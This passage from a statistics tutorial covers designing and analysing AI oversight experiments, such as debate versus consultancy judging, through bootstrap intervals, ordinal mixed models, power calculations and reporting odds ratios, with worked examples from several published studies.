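A bootstrap can only redraw the judges who took part. With four judges there are 35 different combinations, and one resample in 64 contains the same judge four times. Resampling also understates the variance between judges, by a quarter with four judges and by about 4% with 24, according to McCullagh's formulas. Intervals based on the bootstrap standard error can therefore produce too many false positives when there are few judges, as Wald tests do. The overstated residual variance may mask this problem in a noisy experiment, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. If a single AI model does all the judging, only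 the items can be resampled.

The usual two-way methods also assume that observations sharing neither index are independent, as Jochmans (2026) points out in *Two-Way Clustering with Non-Exchangeable Data*. In an oversight experiment, this means that one judge's grade on one item is independent of another judge's grade on another item. This may not hold if the two judges are models from the same developer, or if the two items are answers to nearly the same question. The analyst can instead resample developers or topics as whole groups, if there are enough of them.

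### What a bootstrap of mean grades leaves unsolved

The bootstrap estimates how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample, so it can't correct a poor choice of statistic. In the earlier example where debate had the higher latent mean but the lower mean grade, a bootstrap with enough data would put a narrow interval around the difference of −0.30 grades, which would still rank the protocols in the opposite order from their latent means. Bootstrapping a linear regression likewise gives an interval around its false interaction. An analyst who objects to treating grades as equally spaced has to bootstrap a different statistic, such as the share of grades above each cut-point or a coefficient from an ordinal model.

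### The OpenAI critic study

McAleese and colleagues compared their 1-to-7 ratings in pairs instead of averaging them. Contractors saw four reviews of the same code side by side and rated each one. For each pair of reviews, the researchers recorded only which one was rated higher, counting a tie as half a win for each. The distance between ratings doesn't matter, so ratings of 2 and 1 count the same as ratings of 7 and 3. Comparing ratings from the same contractor also cancels out that contractor's general leniency.

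"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" summarises preferences between code reviews as Elo scores, which are best known from chess. If one source of reviews scores R points higher than another, its predicted win probability is 1/(1 + 10^(−R/400)). Reviews by CriticGPT, OpenAI's trained critic model, were preferred to human reviews 62.8% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs, which corresponds to a lead of about 91 points.

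McAleese and colleagues state that they used a nonparametric bootstrap to compute confidence intervals for the Elo scores, but they don't say whether they resampled pairwise comparisons, coding tasks or contractors. Four reviews of a task produce six comparisons, and each review appears in three of them, so resampling comparisons would treat closely related results as independent. Resampling tasks would keep the six together, but the intervals would still apply only to the same contractors. The human reviews add another source of variation, since other reviewers might have written better or worse ones.

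The study's summary of win rates reports 69% intervals, which extend only about one standard error on each side:

| Comparison | Win rate | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against human | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 | 58.4 to 67.2 |
| Human with CriticGPT against human | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 | 55.8 to 65.0 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 | 56.7 to 68.7 |

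The last column assumes a normal distribution. All three 95% intervals exclude 50%, but the second comparison, on assisting people, would lose significance if its true standard error were about 2.3 times the reported one. The naive bootstrap in the invented experiment underestimated the standard error of a mean grade by about that factor. Comparing reviews within a task removes much of the shared variation, so an error that large is unlikely here. However, contractors often disagreed about which of two reviews was better, particularly when they had no description of a known bug. Readers would need to know the resampling unit and the numbers of tasks and contractors to judge how far the result extends to other raters.

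### Debate against open consultancy

Elasky and colleagues describe their bootstrap in much more detail. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, three on 976 programming problems and two on 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge read the proposer's defence and, under debate, the critic's response, then ruled each proposed answer correct or incorrect.

The outcome was macro-F1. A judge labels each answer correct or incorrect, and each label has an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's uses of that label that are right with the share of answers deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so a judge who approves everything does badly even if most answers are correct. Macro-F1 has no simple standard error, so the bootstrap is a natural choice.

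| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.140 | 0.105 to 0.178 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.140 | 0.061 to 0.227 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.157 | 0.062 to 0.258 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.014 | −0.009 to 0.037 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 | −0.034 to 0.031 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect answers. In these pairings, the critic was better at classifying answers than the judge was when the judge saw only the answer, and judges usually checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and judges checked less when a critic was present. For gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts that involved checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate.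 Because the critic's advantage and the judges' checking always occurred together, the study can't show which matters more. The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Each of the 10,000 bootstrap resamples drew tasks with replacement, kept the debate and consultancy verdicts on each task together, and recalculated both macro-F1 scores. This paired design is sound because the proposer's initial answer was the same under both protocols, so its difficulty largely cancels. Because every task had its own transcript, the intervals also include some of the variation in what the models happened to argue. They apply to new tasks of the same kind, with the same debater, judge and prompts.

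They don't describe other judges or prompts, and Elasky and colleagues' own follow-up shows how much these matter. They gave the transcripts from the first pairing to a larger judge, to the original judge with a simpler prompt, and to the larger judge with the simpler prompt:

| Judge | Gain with original prompt | Gain with simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.140 (0.105 to 0.178) | 0.073 (0.045 to 0.103) |
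| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.033 (0.008 to 0.058) | 0.019 (−0.005 to 0.044) |

None of the three new estimates lies inside the original interval. That interval was calculated correctly, but it did not account for a change of prompt or judge. Debate's score stayed between 0.833 and 0.847, and its gain over consultancy shrank because the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to as much as 0.820. Elasky and colleagues treat 0.073 as the more robust estimate of the gain for the original judge.

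Three out of five is also not an estimate of how often debate helps, because the researchers chose the five pairings and several of the models come from the same developer. An interval that applied to judges in general would require many more judge models, each ruling on the same transcripts, so that the bootstrap could resample judges as well as tasks.

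## Planning sample size and power

The invented experiment would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a debate effect of 0.5, given the judge and item variances assumed earlier. A power calculation shows this while researchers can still recruit more judges, collect more grades or choose a finer scale.

### A formula for independent grades

Suppose two protocols each receive the same number of grades and every grade is independent. In 1993 the statistician Whitehead published a formula for the total number of grades, N, that a proportional-odds model needs:

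N = 12(z₁ + z₂)² / (β²(1 − Σp³))

Here β is the log odds ratio the study should be able to detect. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, z₁ is 1.96, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. Each p is the share of grades in one category, averaged over the two protocols. *artcat* (White, Marley-Zagar and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for groups of unequal size.

The earlier example has thresholds at −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2 and a debate effect of 0.5. The average shares of the five grades are 9.8%, 18.4%, 32.7%, 24.0% and 15.1%, and their cubes add up to 0.06. N is therefore 12 × 7.85 / (0.25 × 0.94), or about 400 grades, 200 under each protocol. For 90% power, N is about 540. Halving the effect to 0.25 quadruples the original 400 to about 1,600.

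The term 1 − Σp³ measures how much information the categories keep, compared with a continuous scale. It is 0.96 when judges use all five grades equally often. If 62% of grades were 5s, as in the earlier example, it would be about 0.76, and the study would need about 500 grades instead of 400.

The hard part is guessing what share of outcomes will fall in each category. The University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* (2024) works through a trial with four outcomes from "very good" to "poor". The planners expect treatment to raise the share of "good" or better from 70% to 85%, an odds ratio of 2.43. They apply that ratio at the other cut-points to get the remaining percentages for the treated group, then average the two groups' percentages. The formula gives 187 patients for 90% power, and 92% of 500 simulated trials with 188 patients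 detected the effect. Uneven groups require more patients, about 210 in total if there are twice as many control patients as treated ones.

The formula slightly overestimates power when effects are very large, because it uses the variance that would apply if there were no effect. White and colleagues checked it with 100,000 simulated trials per setting. For an odds ratio of 0.2 with 56 patients, the formula predicted 90.1% power and the simulations gave 88.4%. For an odds ratio of 0.6, which is about as strong an effect as the 1.65 in the worked example, the formula predicted 90.0% and the simulations gave 89.7%.

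To show that a cheap protocol is no worse than an expensive one, researchers have to choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and rule out anything worse. This usually takes far more data than detecting a difference. In an influenza trial that White and colleagues use as an example, detecting an odds ratio of 1.77 took 322 patients, while showing that a further treatment was no worse than the first, with a margin of 1.33, would take 1,314. For the worked example, the same margin would require about 1,230 independent grades.

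### Adding judges and items

The invented experiment has 240 grades under consultancy and debate together. If the grades were independent, the power to detect an effect of 0.5 would be about 58%. We can allow for differences in how judges and items respond to debate by replacing the residual part of the earlier variance formula with Whitehead's variance.

Suppose the effect varies slightly less than we assumed, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between judges and 0.5 between items. The variance of the estimate is then 12/(240 × 0.94) + 0.16/24 + 0.25/60, or 0.053 + 0.007 + 0.004. The standard error is about 0.25, and the power is about one half.

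| Judges | Items | Grades in the two protocols | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60 | 240 | 0.25 | 51% |
| 24 | 120 | 240 | 0.25 | 52% |
| 24 | 60 | 480 | 0.19 | 73% |
| 48 | 60 | 480 | 0.18 | 77% |
| 24 | 60 | 600 | 0.18 | 80% |
| 52 | 60 | 520 | 0.18 | 80% |

The cheapest way to reach 80% power depends on how much each judge costs. The same 24 judges could reach it by giving about 25 grades each across the two protocols, instead of ten. At ten grades each, the experiment would need 52 judges, which saves 80 grades but requires finding and training 28 more people. Doubling the number of items without collecting more grades would barely increase power, because most of the uncertainty comes from residual variation.

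The design affects power more than any of these changes. If each of the 24 judges worked under only one of the three protocols, and their leniency had a standard deviation of 1, power would fall to about 14%.

These figures depend on slope variances that nobody knows well. If the standard deviations of the effect across judges and across items were twice as large, the judge and item terms alone would contribute 0.043 to the variance of the estimated effect. That variance has to be below about 0.032 for 80% power, so no number of grades from these judges on these items would be enough. Even with the original slope variances, unlimited grading of these items by these judges couldn't give 80% power for an effect below about 0.29.

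The experiment also compares critique assistance with consultancy. White and colleagues note that planners of trials with several treatments usually do a two-group calculation for each comparison with the control. To limit the chance of any false positive across both comparisons to 5%, the researchers can test each at 0.025. Each comparison then needs about 825 grades from the original judges and items, instead of about 600.

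A change in discrimination needs its own power calculation. Suppose debate raises the slope on the reference grade from 0.8 to 1.2, the reference grades are evenly spread, and the change varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is then about 0.18 and power is about 60%. With the mostly good answers described earlier, power drops to about 45%. If the slope rises only to 1.0, power is about 20% even with evenly spread reference grades. Reaching 80% would require the variance of the estimated change to be about 0.0051. Differences between these judges and between these items contribute 0.0017 and 0.0021 of that, however many grades the judges give. The residual part would have to fall from about 0.029 to 0.0013, which would require roughly 5,000 grades, but the 24 judges could give at most 1,440 without any judge grading the same item twice. An experiment meant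 to detect modest gains in discrimination therefore needs more judges and items from the start.

### What a pass mark costs

Researchers sometimes grade answers on a five-level scale and then count only whether each answer passed. Whitehead's formula also works for two categories, so it can show how much this changes the required sample size. The table assumes the same effect of 0.5 at every cut-point. The last two columns account for differences between judges and items.

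| Outcome | Independent grades for 80% power | Grades for 80% power from 24 judges and 60 items | Power with 240 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five grades | 400 | 600 | 51% |
| Pass is 2 or higher | 1,430 | 2,160 | 20% |
| Pass is 3 or higher | 620 | 940 | 37% |
| Pass is 4 or higher | 530 | 800 | 42% |
| Pass is 5 | 980 | 1,490 | 26% |

Even the best pass mark raises the required sample size by about a third. Two of the others would require more grades than the judges and items could provide.

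A finer scale helps most when it divides a large category. White and colleagues start with a trial in which 40% of control patients have a bad outcome and 60% a good one. It needs 216 patients for 90% power. Separating the worst 1% of outcomes doesn't change that number, and separating the next 9% as well lowers it only to 212. Splitting the good outcomes in half lowers it to 154. The Hmisc documentation's *Power and Sample Size for Ordinal Response*, which describes R functions for these calculations, has a similar example with 4,000 patients and an odds ratio of 0.85. Power is 34% when the outcome separates only a tenth of patients from the rest. It rises to 54% and then 67% as further tenths get separate categories, and would be 84% if the outcome were continuous for the 90% outside the first tenth.

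In an oversight experiment where most answers are good, splitting the top grade could therefore greatly reduce the judging needed. But White and colleagues warn that this can let minor differences outweigh important ones. A treatment that keeps healthy patients out of hospital but prevents no deaths may look beneficial overall, leading readers to conclude wrongly that it saves lives. Likewise, a protocol could look better overall because it helps judges separate good answers from excellent ones, even if it does nothing to expose dangerous ones.

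Collapsing can also be the better choice if the effect is confined to one cut-point. In the earlier example where debate turned half of the 5s into 4s, the single odds ratio was about 0.94. Detecting it would take about 25,000 independent grades, while comparing the shares of 5s would take about 700. Software by White and colleagues can calculate in advance how many grades the ordinal model would need, whether or not the odds are proportional. It fits the model to a dataset built from the expected percentages under each protocol, then calculates the required sample size from the average log odds ratio and its variance.

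### Simulating the experiment

The calculations with judges and items are approximations. For example, they ignore that very lenient judges give mostly 5s and so reveal less about any difference between protocols. Before settling on a design, researchers should check its power by simulation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends this general method for research on language technology.

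1. Write out the planned table, with one row for each grade and columns for judge, item, protocol and reference grade.
2. Choose the thresholds, the protocol effect and the standard deviations of all the random terms, preferably from a pilot or a similar study.
3. Draw an intercept and a slope for every judge and item, add a random error to each row and cut the result into grades.
4. Run the complete planned analysis on the simulated grades, including the rules for fits that fail.
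5. Repeat the drawing and the analysis at least 1,000 times. Power is the share of runs with a significant effect in the right direction.
6. Set the average effect to zero, leave the variances as they are and repeat. About 5% of runs should now be significant.
7. Repeat everything for the discrimination coefficient, and then for less favourable assumptions.

For consultancy and debate, with x equal to −½ or ½, four lines of R carry out the third step:

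`u <- rnorm(24, 0, 1)[d$judge] + rnorm(60, 0, 1)[d$item]`

`s <- rnorm(24, 0, 0.4)[d$judge] + rnorm(60, 0, 0.5)[d$item]`

`y <- u + (0.5 + s) * d$x + rlogis(nrow(d))`

`d$grade <- cut(y, c(-Inf, -2, -0.7, 0.7, 2, Inf), labels = 1:5, ordered_result = TRUE)`

The judge and item columns must be factors. Replacing 0.5 with 0 simulates data without an effect. This check is essential because a test that rejects the null hypothesis too easily looks powerful. If 9% of the runs without an effect are significant, the analyst should switch to a better test or a stricter cut-off before comparing designs.

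To study discrimination, the analyst adds the reference grade, its interaction with the protocol, and variation between judges in that interaction. The run without an effect should keep the change in slope at zero but let debate change leniency. Another version should let debate change the spread. These runs show whether either change can produce a false positive in the planned test for better judgment.

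The fourth step matters because researchers often adjust the model after seeing the data. Matuschek and colleagues found that choosing random effects by how well they fit the data can raise power without increasing the false positive rate, so simulating the full model may understate the power of a study that will drop terms. Discarding runs that fail to converge also distorts the estimate, because it then covers only datasets on which the model converged.

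The number of simulation runs limits the precision of the estimated power and false positive rate. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points for an estimated power of 80% and about 0.7 points for an estimated false positive rate of 5%. With 100 runs, the standard errors are about 4 and 2.2 points, so an actual false positive rate of 9% could easily be estimated as 5%.

Card and colleagues also use simulation to show that significant results from small, low-powered studies tend to exaggerate the effect, because only unusually large estimates pass the threshold. In the invented experiment, with a standard error of 0.253, an estimate must be at least 0.496 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.5, the significant estimates average about 0.70. If it is 0.25, they average about 0.63, two and a half times the true effect. A team that used 0.63 to plan a follow-up study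 would recruit far too few judges.

For the same reason, Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the effect a study has just observed. They suggest basing assumptions on earlier data or a pilot and reporting power over a range of plausible values. They conclude from their simulations that the most typical design for human ratings of generated text has too little power to detect the small differences researchers often study.

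### Does an ordinal model halve the work?

Howcroft and Rieser argue that the problem is worse than Card and colleagues thought, because most researchers analyse ratings as equally spaced numbers. To obtain realistic thresholds and variances, they fitted an ordered-probit model to each of six datasets of ratings of machine-written text, covering qualities such as fluency and informativeness. Most of the datasets used six-point scales, and each had between about 3,000 and 41,000 ratings.

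Howcroft and Rieser then simulated comparisons of two systems. Each text received three or ten ratings, and each system had 50, 100 or 500 items. The true difference between the systems was a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the average distance between neighbouring thresholds. The variation between participants and items was the lowest, average or highest in the six-point datasets. Each participant rated 25 items and never saw the same item from both systems. For every combination, they simulated 100 experiments and analysed each with a linear and an ordinal mixed model, both with random intercepts and slopes for participants and items.

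The ordinal model detected the difference more often than the linear model in every setting, particularly when the variance was high or the difference small. With 50 items, it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100. In the appendix, which adds more extreme variances from a five-point dataset, the advantage nearly disappears when the variance is extremely low and grows when it is extremely high.

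A real study may not be able to halve its number of items, because the simulated ratings came from an ordered-probit model and so met the ordinal analysis's assumptions exactly. Robitzsch criticised this kind of simulation for favouring ordinal models by design.

The two analyses also calculated p-values differently. Card and colleagues treated the linear model's test statistics as if they followed a normal distribution, which is too lenient in small samples. Howcroft and Rieser corrected this with a package that approximates the degrees of freedom. For the ordinal model, they used the ordinal package's Wald tests, which still rely on the normal distribution.

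The difference could matter in their smallest experiments. Two systems with 50 items each and three ratings per text need 300 ratings, which take 12 participants. If most of the uncertainty came from differences between participants, a Wald test would give false positives about 9% of the time instead of 5%. It would also appear to have 60% power when a properly calibrated test had 50%.

A simulation with no true difference would show how much of the advantage is real, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports one. The smallest difference in the study is a quarter of the distance between thresholds. With only 100 experiments per setting, each power estimate has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Fitting both models to the same simulated data makes the comparison between them more precise.

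A rough calculation suggests that treating the grades as equally spaced wouldn't by itself double the required sample size. If the grades are independent and distributed as in the worked example, a t-test needs only about 1% more of them than the ordinal model. If 62% of the grades are 5s, it needs about 12% more. Larger differences between participants and items may increase these percentages, but something else probably explains much of a twofold difference.

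*Item response models for the longitudinal analysis of health-related quality of life* (2016) also reports that linear mixed models were at least as powerful as item-response models, which are close relatives of ordinal models. However, its linear models used questionnaire summary scores, which combine several answers and so have more levels than a single grade. Both kinds of model also detected the main effects in the caption study by Thompson and colleagues, but those effects were large.

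The safer course is therefore to choose an ordinal model because it suits the question, and to plan the sample as if the model added no power. Howcroft and Rieser's other advice, to give raters clearer definitions and training, is less controversial. One of their datasets repeated an earlier study with both changes, and the raters agreed more closely. If training cut the standard deviation of judges' errors by a fifth, a debate effect of 0.5 would become 0.625 on the latent scale, and the number of independent grades needed for 80% power would fall from about 400 to about 260.

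### Small experiments with right-or-wrong answers

When each participant gives one right-or-wrong answer, the result can depend heavily on a few people, as in the human debate experiment by Carro and colleagues. Among the 92 judges who read a debate about the statement they were judging, the number who answered correctly rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%), with p = 0.028. After the debate, 19 judges switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched from the true one to the false one.

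McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the 23 judges who switched. If debate made judges equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur about 0.3% of the time. The reported p-value is higher because Carro and colleagues corrected it for the many tests they ran. If one of the 19 had instead moved from true to false, the split would have been 18 to 5 and the corrected p-value about 0.1.

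The gain also depends on a low starting point. The final 57.6% is not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing (p ≈ 0.18).

The comparison with the 80 judges in the consultancy group, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, matters more for choosing between protocols. A significant improvement under debate and a non-significant change under consultancy don't establish that the protocols differ, because that difference needs its own test. The published counts allow a rough test. Debate judges were 8.9 percentage points more accurate at the end, with a standard error of 7.6 points (p is about 0.24). Comparing the changes in accuracy instead gives a difference of 18.8 points, with a standard error of 8.8 (p is about 0.03, before any correction for multiple tests). The second result looks stronger mainly because the debate group started ten points lower. Adjusting for each judge's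 first answer would probably give a result between the two.

Groups of this size have only about 26% power to detect a true difference between 50% and 60% in final accuracy. Reaching 80% power would take about 385 judges per protocol. The simpler before-and-after test also needs a large sample. If debate truly corrected 15% of judges and misled 7%, a study with 92 judges would detect the improvement about 37% of the time, and 80% power would require about 270 judges.

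When planning their sample, Carro and colleagues calculated that 200 participants would give 80.9% power to detect a medium-sized interaction between protocol and prior belief in an analysis of variance with ten groups. That power estimate doesn't apply to McNemar's test on one of the five protocols, or to a comparison of two protocols on a binary outcome.

Judges also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Combining choice and confidence would give a graded outcome, from certain of the false statement to certain of the true one. This could show when a judge became less sure of a wrong answer without abandoning it. Mean confidence rose from 58 to 68 under debate and from 57 to 73 under consultancy. Accuracy didn't improve under consultancy, so the graded outcome would also have penalised misplaced certainty.

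### Counting steps as well as success

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that had a related problem. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks.

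Based on pilot simulations, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with language models to succeed. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power in a one-sided test. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%. Five of 76 people actually succeeded with the internet alone, and four of 77 with language models. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result was compatible with both a large reduction and more than a doubling.

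The planned difference corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.9. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed base rate, the trial had about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 and 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. This calculation avoids the mistake Card and colleagues warn about, since it takes only the base rate from the data and uses hypothetical effects.

A yes-or-no outcome requires a larger sample when success is rare. By Whitehead's formula, when 6% of people succeed, such an outcome carries about a sixth as much information about a common odds ratio as a scale with six equally common levels. Hong and colleagues therefore also divided four of the tasks into steps, recorded the furthest step each participant completed, and fitted a separate Bayesian proportional-odds model to each task. The estimated probability that language models helped people get further ranged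 from 81% to 96% across these tasks.

This analysis was exploratory and answers a different question from the main one. More participants with language models than without them reached 21 of the 22 recorded steps. The exception was the final step of one task. A proportional-odds model assumes the same odds ratio at that step as at the earlier ones, so progress near the start can make success at the end look more likely than the data show. Because the steps had to be completed in order, the sequential models described earlier are a good fit. They could estimate the effect separately at each step, although the last steps would still have few participants.

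## Reporting the comparison

Few readers can tell whether a latent effect of 0.5 is large enough to justify running a debate. Three quantities calculated from the fitted model are easier to use: the predicted percentage of each grade, the difference in mean grade, and the chance that a grade under one protocol exceeds a grade under another.

### From coefficients to grades

In the worked example, where judges and items don't vary, a debate effect of 0.5 raises the share of 5s from 11.9% to 18.2% and the mean grade from 3.00 to 3.33. The mean only summarises the ordinal model's predictions, so the significance test doesn't assume that the grades are equally spaced.

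The chance of a higher grade, about 0.58 by the earlier formula, can also be calculated directly from the predicted grades. Multiplying the probabilities for every pair of grades shows that debate's grade is higher 46.4% of the time, consultancy's is higher 30.8% of the time, and the two are equal 22.8% of the time. The usual rule counts a tie as half a win, which gives 46.4 + 11.4, or 57.8%. If the protocols had the same distribution of grades, the result would be 50%. A report has to state how it counts ties, because dropping them would raise the figure to 60%, while counting only outright wins would lower it to 46% and make debate look worse than consultancy.

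Agresti and Kateri (2017), in *Ordinal Probability Effect Measures for Group Comparisons in Multinomial Cumulative Link Models*, recommend this probability because odds ratios are hard to interpret. They expect a typical doctor to learn more from a 0.66 chance that a drug gives a better response than a placebo than from odds 2.7 times as high. They didn't test this, but even careful writers can misread odds ratios. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* suggests wording an odds ratio of 0.303 as "70% less likely" to report higher physical demand. If 60% of one group gave a rating above some cut-point, that odds ratio would imply 31% in the other group, which makes such a rating only about 50% less likely.

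The probability also makes results from different models comparable. Agresti and Kateri analysed the mental health of 40 people of high or low socioeconomic status, adjusting for stressful life events. The coefficient for status was −0.68 with a probit link, −1.11 with a logit link, −0.87 with a log-log link and −0.65 in a linear regression. The corresponding probabilities that a person of high status is more impaired than one of low status are, in the same order, 0.31, 0.32, 0.29 and 0.33.

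Those figures come from formulas for the latent scale, where ties can't occur. For a logit link, the approximate formula is e^(β/√2) / (1 + e^(β/√2)), which gives 0.587 for the debate effect instead of the 0.578 calculated from the grades. The calculation from grades works for any ordinal model. *Focused median bias reduction* (2026), which applies the measure to adjacent-category models, notes that simple formulas may not exist outside the cumulative-link family.

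When a protocol changes discrimination, the analyst should report the three quantities separately for each reference grade. Protocol B, which raised the slope on the reference grade from 0.8 to 1.2, beats consultancy 61% of the time on answers that deserve a 5 and 39% of the time on answers that deserve a 1. If the reference grades are evenly spread, the average is 50%, which would hide the whole improvement.

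### Odds ratios for one judge and for all judges

Suppose a strict judge passes 10% of answers under consultancy and 25% under debate, while a lenient judge passes 75% and 90%. Debate multiplies each judge's odds of passing an answer by 3. The judges' average pass rate rises from 42.5% to 57.5%, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.83.

Both odds ratios are correct, but the first is conditional on a given judge and the second is marginal, or averaged over judges. Agresti and Natarajan (2001) call these effects cluster-specific and population-averaged. *Will the real subject-specific odds ratio please stand up* illustrates the distinction with an anti-smoking programme that evaluates each person three times. The conditional coefficient is generally further from zero than the marginal one, because the marginal one averages over judges who start at very different points on the logistic curve.

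A cumulative-link mixed model gives the conditional odds ratio, for a given judge and a given item. If the random intercepts for judges and for items each have a standard deviation of 1, and debate has the same latent effect on everyone, the grades are:

| Judges and items | Protocol | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge and item | Consultancy | 11.9% | 21.3% | 33.6% | 21.3% | 11.9% | 3.00 |
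| Typical judge and item | Debate | 7.6% | 15.6% | 31.8% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 3.33 |
| Average over all | Consultancy | 18.4% | 19.1% | 25.0% | 19.1% | 18.4% | 3.00 |
| Average over all | Debate | 13.2% | 16.2% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 24.9% | 3.29 |

The conditional odds ratio is 1.65 at every cut-point, while the averaged odds ratio is between 1.44 and 1.49. The gain in mean grade shrinks less, from 0.33 to 0.29. The chance that debate's grade is higher falls from 58% to 56%, because the two grades now come from different judges and different items.

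A short simulation in R gives the averaged figures:

`tau <- c(-2, -0.7, 0.7, 2)`

`u <- rnorm(1e5, 0, 1) + rnorm(1e5, 0, 1)`

`p <- function(b) diff(c(0, colMeans(plogis(outer(-b - u, tau, "+"))), 1))`

`s <- outer(p(0.5), p(0)); sum(s[lower.tri(s)]) + sum(diag(s)) / 2`

The first line sets the thresholds and the second draws judges and items. `p(0)` and `p(0.5)` are the grade probabilities under consultancy and debate, and the last line calculates the chance that debate's grade is higher. Heiss (2022), in *Marginal and conditional effects for GLMMs with {marginaleffects}*, explains how to use the R package to get both kinds of effect from fitted mixed models.

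The conditional odds ratio describes an effect for one judge, such as how much debate would change an expert's verdict on a particular answer. An organisation choosing a protocol for all its reviewers needs the averaged figures, so a report should normally give these first. It can also include an averaged odds ratio for readers who want a relative measure. Karlson and Jann (2023) describe how to estimate one by predicting the outcome for every case under each treatment and averaging the predictions. Agresti and Tarantola (2018) also discuss measures based on the probabilities of the extreme categories. In the example, the share of 5s rises by 6.5 percentage points.

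The conditional odds ratio still belongs in the report, labelled as conditional and presented with the random-effect variances. Without the label and variances, readers can't compare it with an odds ratio from a study that used different judges or left out the random effects.

Each quantity also needs an interval. The standard error of the debate effect in the invented experiment was about 0.27, so the 95% interval for the coefficient is −0.02 to 1.02. Running the same simulation at those limits, with the variances held fixed, gives intervals of roughly −0.01 to 0.58 for the difference in mean grade and 50% to 62% for the chance that debate's grade is higher. A Bayesian analyst can repeat the calculation for every posterior draw, which also accounts for uncertainty in the thresholds and variances.

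### One set of ratings, three intervals

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analysed the same ratings in three ways in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to make its predictions partly through 33,732 named concepts. Another model had written the names, so the researchers wanted to know whether people thought the names fitted the concepts.

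Eight annotators saw lists of words associated with a concept and rated how well each candidate name fitted, from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written it. The candidates were the AI-written name, usually two names that other annotators had written, and two decoys from related concepts. Across 34 concepts, the AI-written names averaged 3.98 over 205 ratings, and the human names averaged 3.50 over 402.

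| Analysis | Advantage of AI-written names | 95% interval | Distance from no effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal mixed model | Odds ratio 2.38 | 1.23 to 4.01 | 2.9 |
| Gaussian mixed model | 0.47 grades | 0.28 to 0.65 | 5.0 |
| Paired comparison | 0.62 chance of a higher rating | 0.58 to 0.66 | 5.9 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published intervals, using the logarithm of the odds ratio in the first row. All three analyses favour the AI-written names, but the ordinal model's estimate is much less certain.

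The appendix lists the ordinal model's random intercepts, which are for annotators, concepts, names and scoring contexts, but it doesn't give the random terms of the Gaussian model, which treats the ratings as equally spaced numbers. The appendix also describes the paired interval as a cluster bootstrap without identifying the clusters.

The intercept for names probably explains much of the difference. Either an AI or a human wrote each name, so a name's quality doesn't cancel when the analysis compares the two kinds. The design resembles an oversight experiment in which each item appears under only one protocol. If eight annotators dislike the same clumsy name, their eight low ratings are mostly evidence about that name. Twenty of the 34 concepts supplied 160 of the 205 sets of ratings, so such repetition was common.

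The two narrower intervals are about as wide as they would be without such repetition. Given the published standard deviations, 607 independent ratings would give the difference in means a standard error of 0.093, and the Gaussian interval implies 0.094. If a quarter of the paired comparisons were ties, 402 independent pairs would give a standard error of 0.021, and the bootstrap interval implies 0.020. But the 402 pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same 205 ratings of AI-written names.

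These matches suggest that neither analysis fully accounted for differences between names, though they don't prove that the analyses ignored them. If names for the same concept differed in quality with a standard deviation of half a grade, and each concept had two human names, the standard error of the difference in means would be about 0.14, and the interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.74. A bootstrap that resampled whole concepts, with all their names and ratings, would capture this variation, but one that resampled annotators or single sets of ratings would largely miss it.

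Madsen and colleagues present the Gaussian and paired analyses as checks that need fewer modelling assumptions. The paired comparison does not assume equal spacing between grades, but it does treat repeated ratings as independent, which is a more dangerous assumption here. The three analyses agree, but this is only modestly reassuring because they all use the same ratings. The ordinal interval is the best one to quote for the strength of the evidence, and the difference of 0.47 grades helps readers judge the size of the effect.

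Even the ordinal interval may be too narrow for a claim about other annotators, because the model has no random slope to account for differences in how strongly annotators prefer AI-written names. If that preference had a standard deviation of 0.5 across annotators on the latent scale, the standard error with only eight annotators would rise from about 0.30 to 0.35. The interval would probably still exclude an odds ratio of 1.

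The study's power calculation looks too optimistic for the same reason. Madsen and colleagues report more than 99% power to detect the observed difference with about 20 fully rated concepts. But with the ordinal model's standard error, the study would detect a true effect equal to the estimate only about 80% of the time, even with all 34 concepts.

### Several protocols and outcomes

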